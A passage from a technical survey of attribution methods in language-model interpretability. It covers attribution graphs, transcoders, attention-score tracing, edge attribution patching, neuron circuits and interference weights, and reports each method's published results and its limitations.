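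The best method can depend on the model family. Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with the relevance rules of Ali and colleagues, which treat the attention weights as constants, and with AttnLRP, which doesn't. ALTI-Logit is a later version of ALTI that explains a particular logit. It splits the logit into direct contributions from each attention and MLP block, then uses ALTI's matrices to trace only the attention contributions back to input tokens. The table shows how highly each method ranked a verb's subject when explaining the choice between the verb's singular and plural forms. A score of 1 means that the subject always came first.

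| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Relevance rules with fixed attention | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. On Llama, ALTI-Logit also assigned high importance to the start-of-text token, a common attention sink. Holding the attention weights constant may be more harmful in Llama, but the methods differ in other ways. The test assumes that the model relies on the subject, so it measures how well the attributions agree with grammar rather than with the effect of an intervention.

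### What remains approximate

The vectors in DecompX and DePass add up exactly to the network's activations, but as with relevance propagation, many different splits have the same total. If a ReLU receives 2 from one token and −1 from another, it outputs 1. DecompX gives the tokens 2 and −1. DePass divides the output with a softmax and gives them 0.95 and 0.05, so the token that lowered the output gets a small positive share. The softmax also gives positive shares to tokens that contribute nothing to the neuron. With 98 such tokens present, they would together receive 93% of the output, and the first token would receive only 7%. The problem is smaller when a neuron's inputs are large, because the softmax then concentrates on the largest.

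Biases belong to no token, so a complete decomposition needs a rule for dividing them among the tokens. DecompX divides each bias in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each token's vector. With the three vectors from the worked example and a bias of (1, 1), the two tokens whose vectors nearly cancel would receive 86% of the bias. Leaving biases out changed DecompX's masking results by at most 0.016, and slightly improved them on three of the four datasets. Dividing the biases makes the scores add up to the logit, but does little to improve the ranking of tokens.

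Holding attention fixed leaves out a token's effect on the weights of other tokens. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and their value vectors would add 4 and 0 to a logit at full weight. The output is 2, and the decomposition gives the tokens 2 and 0. But if we remove the second token, the softmax gives the first a weight of 1 and the output rises to 4. The second token was lowering the logit by 2 even though its vector contributed nothing. Hong and colleagues consider it an advantage that freezing "eliminates second-order effects", but these effects are still present in the model and are only missing from the explanation.

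Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to include such effects in models that generate text. They combine a measure of influence between tokens across layers, second derivatives, and the change in the model's predictions when a token is masked. They report more faithful attributions than existing methods. However, second derivatives describe how the slope changes near the actual input, and removing a token can change the attention weights far more than a small change to the input would.

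## Attribution graphs: freezing the nonlinearities

DecompX and DePass hold the attention weights fixed, but they still need a rule for dividing each MLP neuron's output among its inputs. An attribution graph avoids this division by treating every nonlinear unit as a node. The edges into a node add up to its input, and the nonlinear step happens inside the node. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for language models. Each graph exactly describes how a model processed one prompt, but it may not predict what happens when something changes.

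### Replacing the MLPs with sparse features

Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "digital". A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's encoder vector. The feature's activation equals the pre-activation if that exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

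In an ordinary, per-layer transcoder, each feature writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. The team mostly used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ Σ (over features in layers up to ℓ) activation × decoder vector for layer ℓ

The largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token and an error of about 21.7%.

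These errors matter when the features replace the MLPs completely, because each layer then receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers below. The replacement predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model only half the time on prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence.

The team therefore builds a "local replacement model" for each prompt. It adds the difference between the true and reconstructed MLP outputs as a constant error term, and holds the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt, so that the direct effects between features are linear. On that prompt, every activation and logit matches the original model.

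### Edges that add up

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation, a_s, times a weight:

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σ (over layers ℓ that s writes to before t) decoder of s for layer ℓ · J · encoder of t

Here J is the matrix of derivatives that maps a change in the stream where s writes to the resulting change where t reads. The calculation blocks gradients through the MLPs, attention weights and normalisation denominators, so J covers only the residual connections and the frozen value and output matrices of the heads. Multiplying J out gives a sum over all the paths through these components, so a single edge may combine many paths through the original network.

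The edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation. In one example, the 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main routes, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They led through features that promote the right letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" had very little influence, perhaps because it acts mainly by changing the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed.

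### Influence without signs

A graph can have millions of edges, so the team needs a way to find the important nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total entering the same target, so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these normalised edges, with a row for each target, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This is Wright's series for total effects, with shares in place of coefficients. The table shows the running example at x = 1. When k = 1, the output contains a product of the hidden units, which a graph with linear edges cannot represent without a further rule. The rule used here gives each unit half of the product.

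| | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from h1 to y | 6 | 5 |
| Edge from h2 to y | −4 | −5 |
| Normalised edges | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Influence of x on y | 1 | 1 |
| True effect of moving x from 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 |

The input x has an influence of 1 in both columns, although its net effect is 0 in the second. It is the only source, so it receives the whole share, as with the rescaled path coefficients earlier. Influence measures how much of the total contribution to the output comes from a node, and contributions of opposite sign add instead of canceling. The slope of the frozen model is the sum over paths of the product of the signed weights along each path, which is 6 − 4 = 2 when k = 0.

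Ignoring signs is sensible for pruning, since it keeps strong paths that cancel each other. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically keeps one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and changing them can greatly change the graph's size. On another acronym prompt, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236.

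### How much the error terms hide

Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops without an explanation. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from token embeddings rather than error nodes. For a representative prompt about contacting a patent examiner, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size.

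A second score allows partial credit. It is the average, over the influential nodes, of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The two types scored nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The two results are compatible because a longer path is more likely to pass through an error node. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a word to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

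Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can misrepresent the original network. For a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, the per-layer graph had a path with seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer graph merged them into features in the first layer. Some of the "Copenhagen" features in the per-layer graph also activated a "Denmark" feature, after which the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model also has this interaction, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

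Sometimes error nodes obscure almost all of the computation. When the team gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

### From exact accounting to prediction

A graph with a high replacement score can still be a poor guide to interventions. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives an edge of 3 from feature A and an edge of −1 from feature B. Its activation is 2. Removing B raises it to 3, as the edge predicts. Removing A lowers the pre-activation to −1 and switches the feature off, so its activation falls by 2 instead of the 3 that the edge predicts.

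An intervention can also switch on features that were inactive on the prompt and so have no nodes in the graph. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. A graph of active features omits the suppressed ones, even when the model answers because they are inactive. An intervention may also change the attention weights, normalisation denominators and error terms, all of which the local replacement model holds constant.

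Ameisen and colleagues ran three sets of tests. In the first, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output, which in turn predicted it better than the feature's activation. Composing edges over several steps therefore added useful information.

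The second test measured the effect of each ablation on other features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the relative change in the target feature was 0.72. This is good agreement, but the test favoured the graph by ignoring the signs of the effects and keeping the original model's attention weights fixed. With attention fixed, direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", as the team acknowledges, because the intervention uses the same linear weights as the edge. Only indirect effects, such as A changing C through B, really test the graph, and the overall correlation combines them with the direct ones.

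In the third test, the team made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Both got worse with depth, as small errors in one layer became inputs to the next. The error in the size of the effects grew much faster than the error in their direction. The team suspects this is because the normalisation denominators are frozen, whereas in the original model they grow with the stream and limit the effect of a change. Attention was again fixed in both models, so the results would probably be worse if it could respond to the changes.

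*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. It compared indirect influence in the graph with the effect of ablating one feature at a time in the original model, because an internally consistent graph may still mispredict that model. The agreement was comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found, although the targets came from *DifFRACT*'s own case studies.

The case studies in *Circuit Tracing* are encouraging but coarse. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The researchers also usually changed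 groups of features together, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Setting features to zero often changed the answer too little, so they used negative values.

### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention causes a more basic problem when the interesting part of a computation is the choice of where to attend. A simple case is induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but this only shows that the model copied the word. The graph cannot show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

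The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. The graph shows that the model answered "B" by copying the letter B, but not how it identified B as the right answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add an explanation of the attention scores, the numbers that the softmax turns into weights. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, and each is a linear function of the residual stream at its position. If f_i are the vectors that add up to the stream at the query position, and g_j those at the key position, then

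score = Σ (over i) Σ (over j) f_i · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · g_j

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The vectors include a bias and an error term, so the sum is exact. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. This suits an interaction better than a single score per feature would, because there is no need to divide a joint effect between the two.

The next step is to find which heads carry a given edge. This is hard in the original graphs because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead extract features from the residual stream after every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so the attention part of each edge is a simple sum over the heads in one layer. However, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so their scores may be accurate only very close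 to the particular prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end had high attention scores because they responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". Pushing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features negative in the keys of the relevant heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead.

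That experiment required changing 3–10% of all the model's heads. When the team froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate for the changes. Tests with fixed attention leave out this compensation, among other effects.

A question about bananas shows how much the original graphs could miss. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carried that input. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

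The repair is only partial. The softmax converts scores into attention weights by making positions compete, so a token can lower the output merely by taking attention from another token, as the previous section showed. The calculation gives scores for every position, but researchers still have to look for this competition by hand. The edges also still use the observed attention weights as fixed multipliers. The new terms explain those multipliers but don't add the influence of the queries and keys to the path products. Error nodes also remain a problem, and in the multiple-choice example they obscured how the model recognised the correct answer.

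### Scoring edges by their effect on the output

A different kind of edge score needs no composition. Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced, estimates how much the final output would change if one edge carried its value from another input:

score(u → v) = (change in the output of u) · (gradient of the final output with respect to the input of v)

By the chain rule, the gradient includes every route from v to the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each edge.

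In the running example with k = 1 and gradients taken at x = 1, the edges from x to h1 and from h1 to y both score 4, because there is only one route through h1. Both edges on the other route score −6. The scores 4 and −6 are the natural indirect effects of the two hidden units. Multiplying the scores along a path (4 × 4 = 16) would be a mistake, because each 4 already measures the whole route.

Because the score uses a single slope, it can be badly wrong when the output levels off. In 2024, Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed an integrated version that averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the running example it gives 5 and −5, the same as the integrated path contributions. The two methods can differ when a unit's activation follows a curve, because the integrated version of the score averages the slopes first and then multiplies by the total change.

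The edge scores of Ameisen and colleagues show what determined a feature's activation, whether or not that feature affected the output. Edge attribution patching shows which edges matter for the output, but not how they combine. It gives every edge into a component a score of 0 if the effects of the component's routes to the output cancel. However, its gradients pass through the queries, keys and normalisation, so they include the effects of small changes in attention, which an attribution graph omits.

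### Circuits made of neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors create the error nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. They run the model normally and change only the backward pass, using the following rules.

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
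|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the denominator constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Activation function, x·σ(x) | Hold σ(x) constant |
| Product of two signals in an MLP | Halve the gradient to each |

The first two rules come from Ali and colleagues. The third gives each neuron the multiplier f(x)/x, as DecompX does, and the fourth is the equal split from relevance propagation. Together, the four rules conserve the total attribution from layer to layer. A neuron's score is its change in activation times the modified gradient.

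Arora and colleagues tested the scores on four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. One test kept only the selected neurons and set the rest to their average activations, while the other set only the selected neurons to their averages. With about 200 neurons, the selected set almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb, and almost none of the preference remained without it. The relevance-based scores did better than Integrated Gradients in nearly every comparison, with one backward pass instead of ten.

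The result also depends on what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix mixes the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, with Integrated Gradients, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With the relevance-based scores, they were about as small as circuits of features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations. Because the team ran its ablations on the original model, they are better evidence of faithfulness than conservation is. However, they test only the selected set of neurons, not the weight of each edge.

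Whether a person can understand such a circuit is a separate question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write to the residual stream rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, those about a password cracker called John the Ripper and those about who wrote one of the Gospels. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise characterize neurons as sparse and concisely describable.

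Naming the nodes is still slow. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates it by grouping neurons that respond to the same input tokens and promote the same outputs, then having language models describe each group. Each description is scored by how well another model can use it to predict the group's attributions. On questions about US state capitals, automatic and human descriptions predicted input attributions about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. Automatic descriptions predicted effects on the output better, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for human descriptions.

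Relevance rules can also connect learned features through the original MLPs. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this to study how a reasoning model differs from its base model. Its features capture only the difference and connect through the base model, so each edge includes indirect effects through the base model's MLPs, unlike the edges of Ameisen and colleagues.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

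All these graphs record how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this falls short of explaining the computation. Unlike a computational graph, an attribution graph has no functions at its nodes, so calculating the output from the input still requires the original model.

In the running example with k = 1, the edges into y at x = 1 are 5 and −5. According to the graph, doubling the input would double both edges and leave their sum at 0, but the true output at x = 2 is −4. The graph does not record that the hidden units multiply each other, and nobody could recover this from the two edge values.

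Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that gradient-based edges underestimate effects through a saturated softmax. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens with otherwise equal scores, and a feature raises the first token's score by 7, giving it a weight of 0.999. Based on the slope at that point, removing the feature should lower the weight by about 0.006, but it actually lowers it by 0.5. With the attention weights frozen, the predicted change would be zero.

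The paper's own method divides a model's weight matrices into simple parts, called subcomponents, rather than its activations into features. Training encourages a division in which only a few subcomponents matter on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination. To enforce this, training uses an adversary that searches for the most damaging partial ablations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, very small by current standards.

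They used the adversary to examine how small circuits can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest sufficient set found six subcomponents in two paths, one that carried the femaleness of "princess" forward and one that detected the verb. Running only these six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the adversary chose which of the remaining parts to leave partly active, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts could promote "her" but could not suppress the competing answers that other parts of the model would produce.

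Including the adversary in the search gave a graph of 150 subcomponents. Its worst-case probability was 0.443, so even this graph was incomplete. A second example, in which the model closes an angled bracket, shows the same problem when subcomponents are removed. Removing certain attention subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, but removing them from the selected circuit, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability close to 1.

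Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching off everything else. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues passed a similar test, which set everything else to its average value instead of zero, but it's unclear how well they would hold up against an adversary. The adversarial standard may be too strict, because an adversary can combine small, random effects from parts that the model doesn't normally use. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness to demand. They still consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows, and they use gradient-based graphs of their own subcomponents this way.

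Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the transcoder graphs, has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

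## From one input to many

An attribution graph describes how a model handled one prompt. To learn how the model usually adds numbers or chooses a pronoun, an analyst needs an explanation that is global in the other sense, meaning it holds across many inputs. The analyst can score each prompt separately and average the results, or read connections from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

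### Multiply first, then average

Averaging path contributions across prompts is sound if it is the last step. A complete method gives path contributions that add up to the change in output on each prompt, so their averages add up to the average change. Averaging each edge across prompts first and then multiplying along the paths generally gives a different result.

Suppose A affects C only through B, and each of the two edges has a strength of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Both edges average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25 for the path from A to C. The path's true average strength depends on how often both edges have a strength of 1 on the same prompt.

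| When the edges are active | Product of averages | Covariance | True average path effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always together | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average product of two edge strengths across prompts is the product of their averages plus their covariance, as with slopes along an integration route. An analyst who has stored only the averaged edges can't recover the covariance.

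The influence matrix of an attribution graph also multiplies edges, so analysts should compute it for each prompt before averaging. This works only if the same nodes appear on different prompts, and learned features are often too specific for that. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

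### What a correct average hides

In the running example with k = 0, moving x from 0 to 1 gives path contributions of 6 and −4. Moving it from 0 to −1 gives −6 and 4. Over a dataset with equal numbers of both changes, each path's average contribution is zero, although both paths are active every time. Averaging the absolute values gives 6 and 4 but loses the signs. Dividing each contribution by the change in x before averaging recovers the coefficients, 6 and −4, but in a nonlinear network the coefficients can also change sign from one input to another.

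Averaging over prompts also makes rare mechanisms easy to miss. A path that adds 10 to a logit on 1% of prompts has an average contribution of 0.1, so it ranks below a path that always adds 0.2, even if the rare path determines the answer whenever it is active.

An average can also blend mechanisms that the model uses on different kinds of prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt by identifying the signals that made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. The name mover L9H9 appeared in both clusters, but the signals it received on the same token had a negative cosine similarity, so they would partly cancel in an average.

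When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify a correct name that comes first, and on those prompts L9H9 used more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by the wording of the prompt instead. The descriptions are tentative because a language model both wrote and judged them, but the clusters don't depend on them.

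### One circuit from many prompts

Methods such as edge attribution patching usually average each edge's score over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts rely on different mechanisms by mixing addition problems with "entity binding" prompts, which ask which object is in which box. The table shows how well circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B preserved the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches a model with every edge ablated.

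| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit. A high score therefore doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism. A combined graph can also join an edge from one task to an edge from the other, creating a path that no prompt uses. This is the "never together" case in the first table.

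The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Transfer worked in only one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in 7. They suggest clustering the prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then testing whether the clusters' circuits behave differently.

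That test is necessary because circuits with different edges may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed, but edges found only for rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency gave different edges, which suggests that the searches found different but interchangeable routes.

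The tests could detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the two rules produced circuits that differed in structure and function. But the tests on Pythia did not examine features inside a component, and Franco and colleagues found their differences at that finer level, in the signals reaching a single head.

The size of the nodes also affects how stable a circuit looks across prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task, but ablating one task's circuit reduced performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

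### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

Two papers from 2024 used transcoders to look for connections that hold for every prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, split the direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token position into two factors:

contribution = activation of the source × (source's decoder vector · target's encoder vector)

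The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product, often called a virtual weight, does not. Patching one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would too. Virtual weights can help answer this without finding a prompt for every case.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the idea by working out what features in GPT-2 small responded to without reading the text that activated them. For one feature, they combined virtual weights with activations on hidden prompts and found inputs from features for surnames, years, an opening bracket and semicolons. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed this by checking the text. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) later applied the same split to a biology model.

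In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) called the constancy of these weights "edge invariance". They expected a source that activates a target on one prompt to do so on others, unless new inputs suppress the target. They also noted that only single steps are sure to be linear, because an inactive feature passes nothing on.

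If we ignore normalisation, the average slope along a path that runs only through features and the residual stream is therefore the product of its virtual weights multiplied by the fraction of prompts on which all the intermediate features are active together. We can compute the weights from the model and transcoder alone, but we have to measure the fraction on data.

### Interference between features

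A model stores far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If each feature's encoder and decoder vectors are the same, every feature has a virtual weight of −0.5 to each of the other two, even if the model's task is only to copy each feature forward. Researchers call such unwanted connections interference weights. They may be harmless if the features never occur together.

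Size alone does not identify them. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature led to apparently unrelated features. They therefore adjusted each virtual weight V by how strongly the source and target are active together. With a_s and a_t for the two activations, the adjusted score is

TWERA = V × average of (a_s × a_t) / average of a_t

The name stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". Many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense when ranked this way.

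A virtual weight of 5 between features that never occur together now scores 0. But a weight of 0.1 scores 8 if the source's activation averages 80 where the target is active, so the correction can promote weak connections as well as remove spurious ones. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the scores depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation. The scores also miss inhibition, because if one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together and the score is zero, however strong the inhibition. Because TWERA averages each edge separately, multiplying the scores along a path would repeat the mistake in the opening example.

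Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, compared two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the observed weights and those the model would have with enough room for every feature. The other is based on whether removing a weight worsens the model's predictions. In their simplest toy model, networks trained from different random seeds agreed on the useful weights but not on the interference.

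*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) used the second definition to find interference in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

Interference weights are still part of the network. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. A patch that activates two features which normally never occur together could also make such a weight affect the computation. An explanation that removes interference may therefore describe ordinary behaviour better but predict the effects of some interventions less accurately.

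### A global circuit for addition

Ameisen and colleagues got a much clearer global graph by restricting the inputs to the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept only features active on at least 10 of these prompts, which left 2,931 features in their 18-layer model. Unlike weighting by co-activation, this filter can keep an inhibitory connection between features that are never active on the same prompt.

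The small domain also made the features easier to interpret. The team could plot each feature's activation on a grid of every a and b, which completely describes its behaviour on these prompts. With these plots, most of the connections made sense. Some features detected one of the numbers being added and fed "lookup table" features, which responded to combinations such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. The lookup features in turn fed features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5.

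The intermediate step is necessary. If a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, then

input for 1+4 + input for 2+3 = input for 1+3 + input for 2+4

A feature that responds to both 1+4 and 2+3 must also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, so it cannot respond only to sums of 5. No graph of a single prompt could show this constraint, because it involves four different addition problems.

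### Why wider circuits remain hard to read

Outside addition, the team had some success. They found, for example, that features for particular kinds of harm feed more general "harmful request" features in Haiku. But they found most global connections difficult to understand, partly because of interference and partly because of attention. Virtual weights as defined above cover only direct connections through the residual stream, while the edges of an attribution graph also include routes through attention heads. Researchers could calculate a virtual weight through every head, but they would still need to explain when each head attends to which token, and they would miss routes that pass through several heads.

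Turner and colleagues found a case where leaving out attention would be misleading. A feature that responds to line breaks depended mainly on which token was present and whether the surrounding text looked like code. Its largest positive direct weights came from token positions, so the direct weights alone would suggest that it depends on position. But position also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancelled.

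There are also many useful weights. Turner and colleagues expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss, which measures prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats from roughly 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of the weights improved predictions on average. A single weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others. The team estimates that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They think choosing different nodes is more likely to give a readable circuit than finding a better way to filter these weights.

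Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models with most of their weights fixed at zero. The circuits for simple tasks were small and often easy to understand, but making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori later replicated the work and found that such circuits can still be unfaithful to what the model computes.
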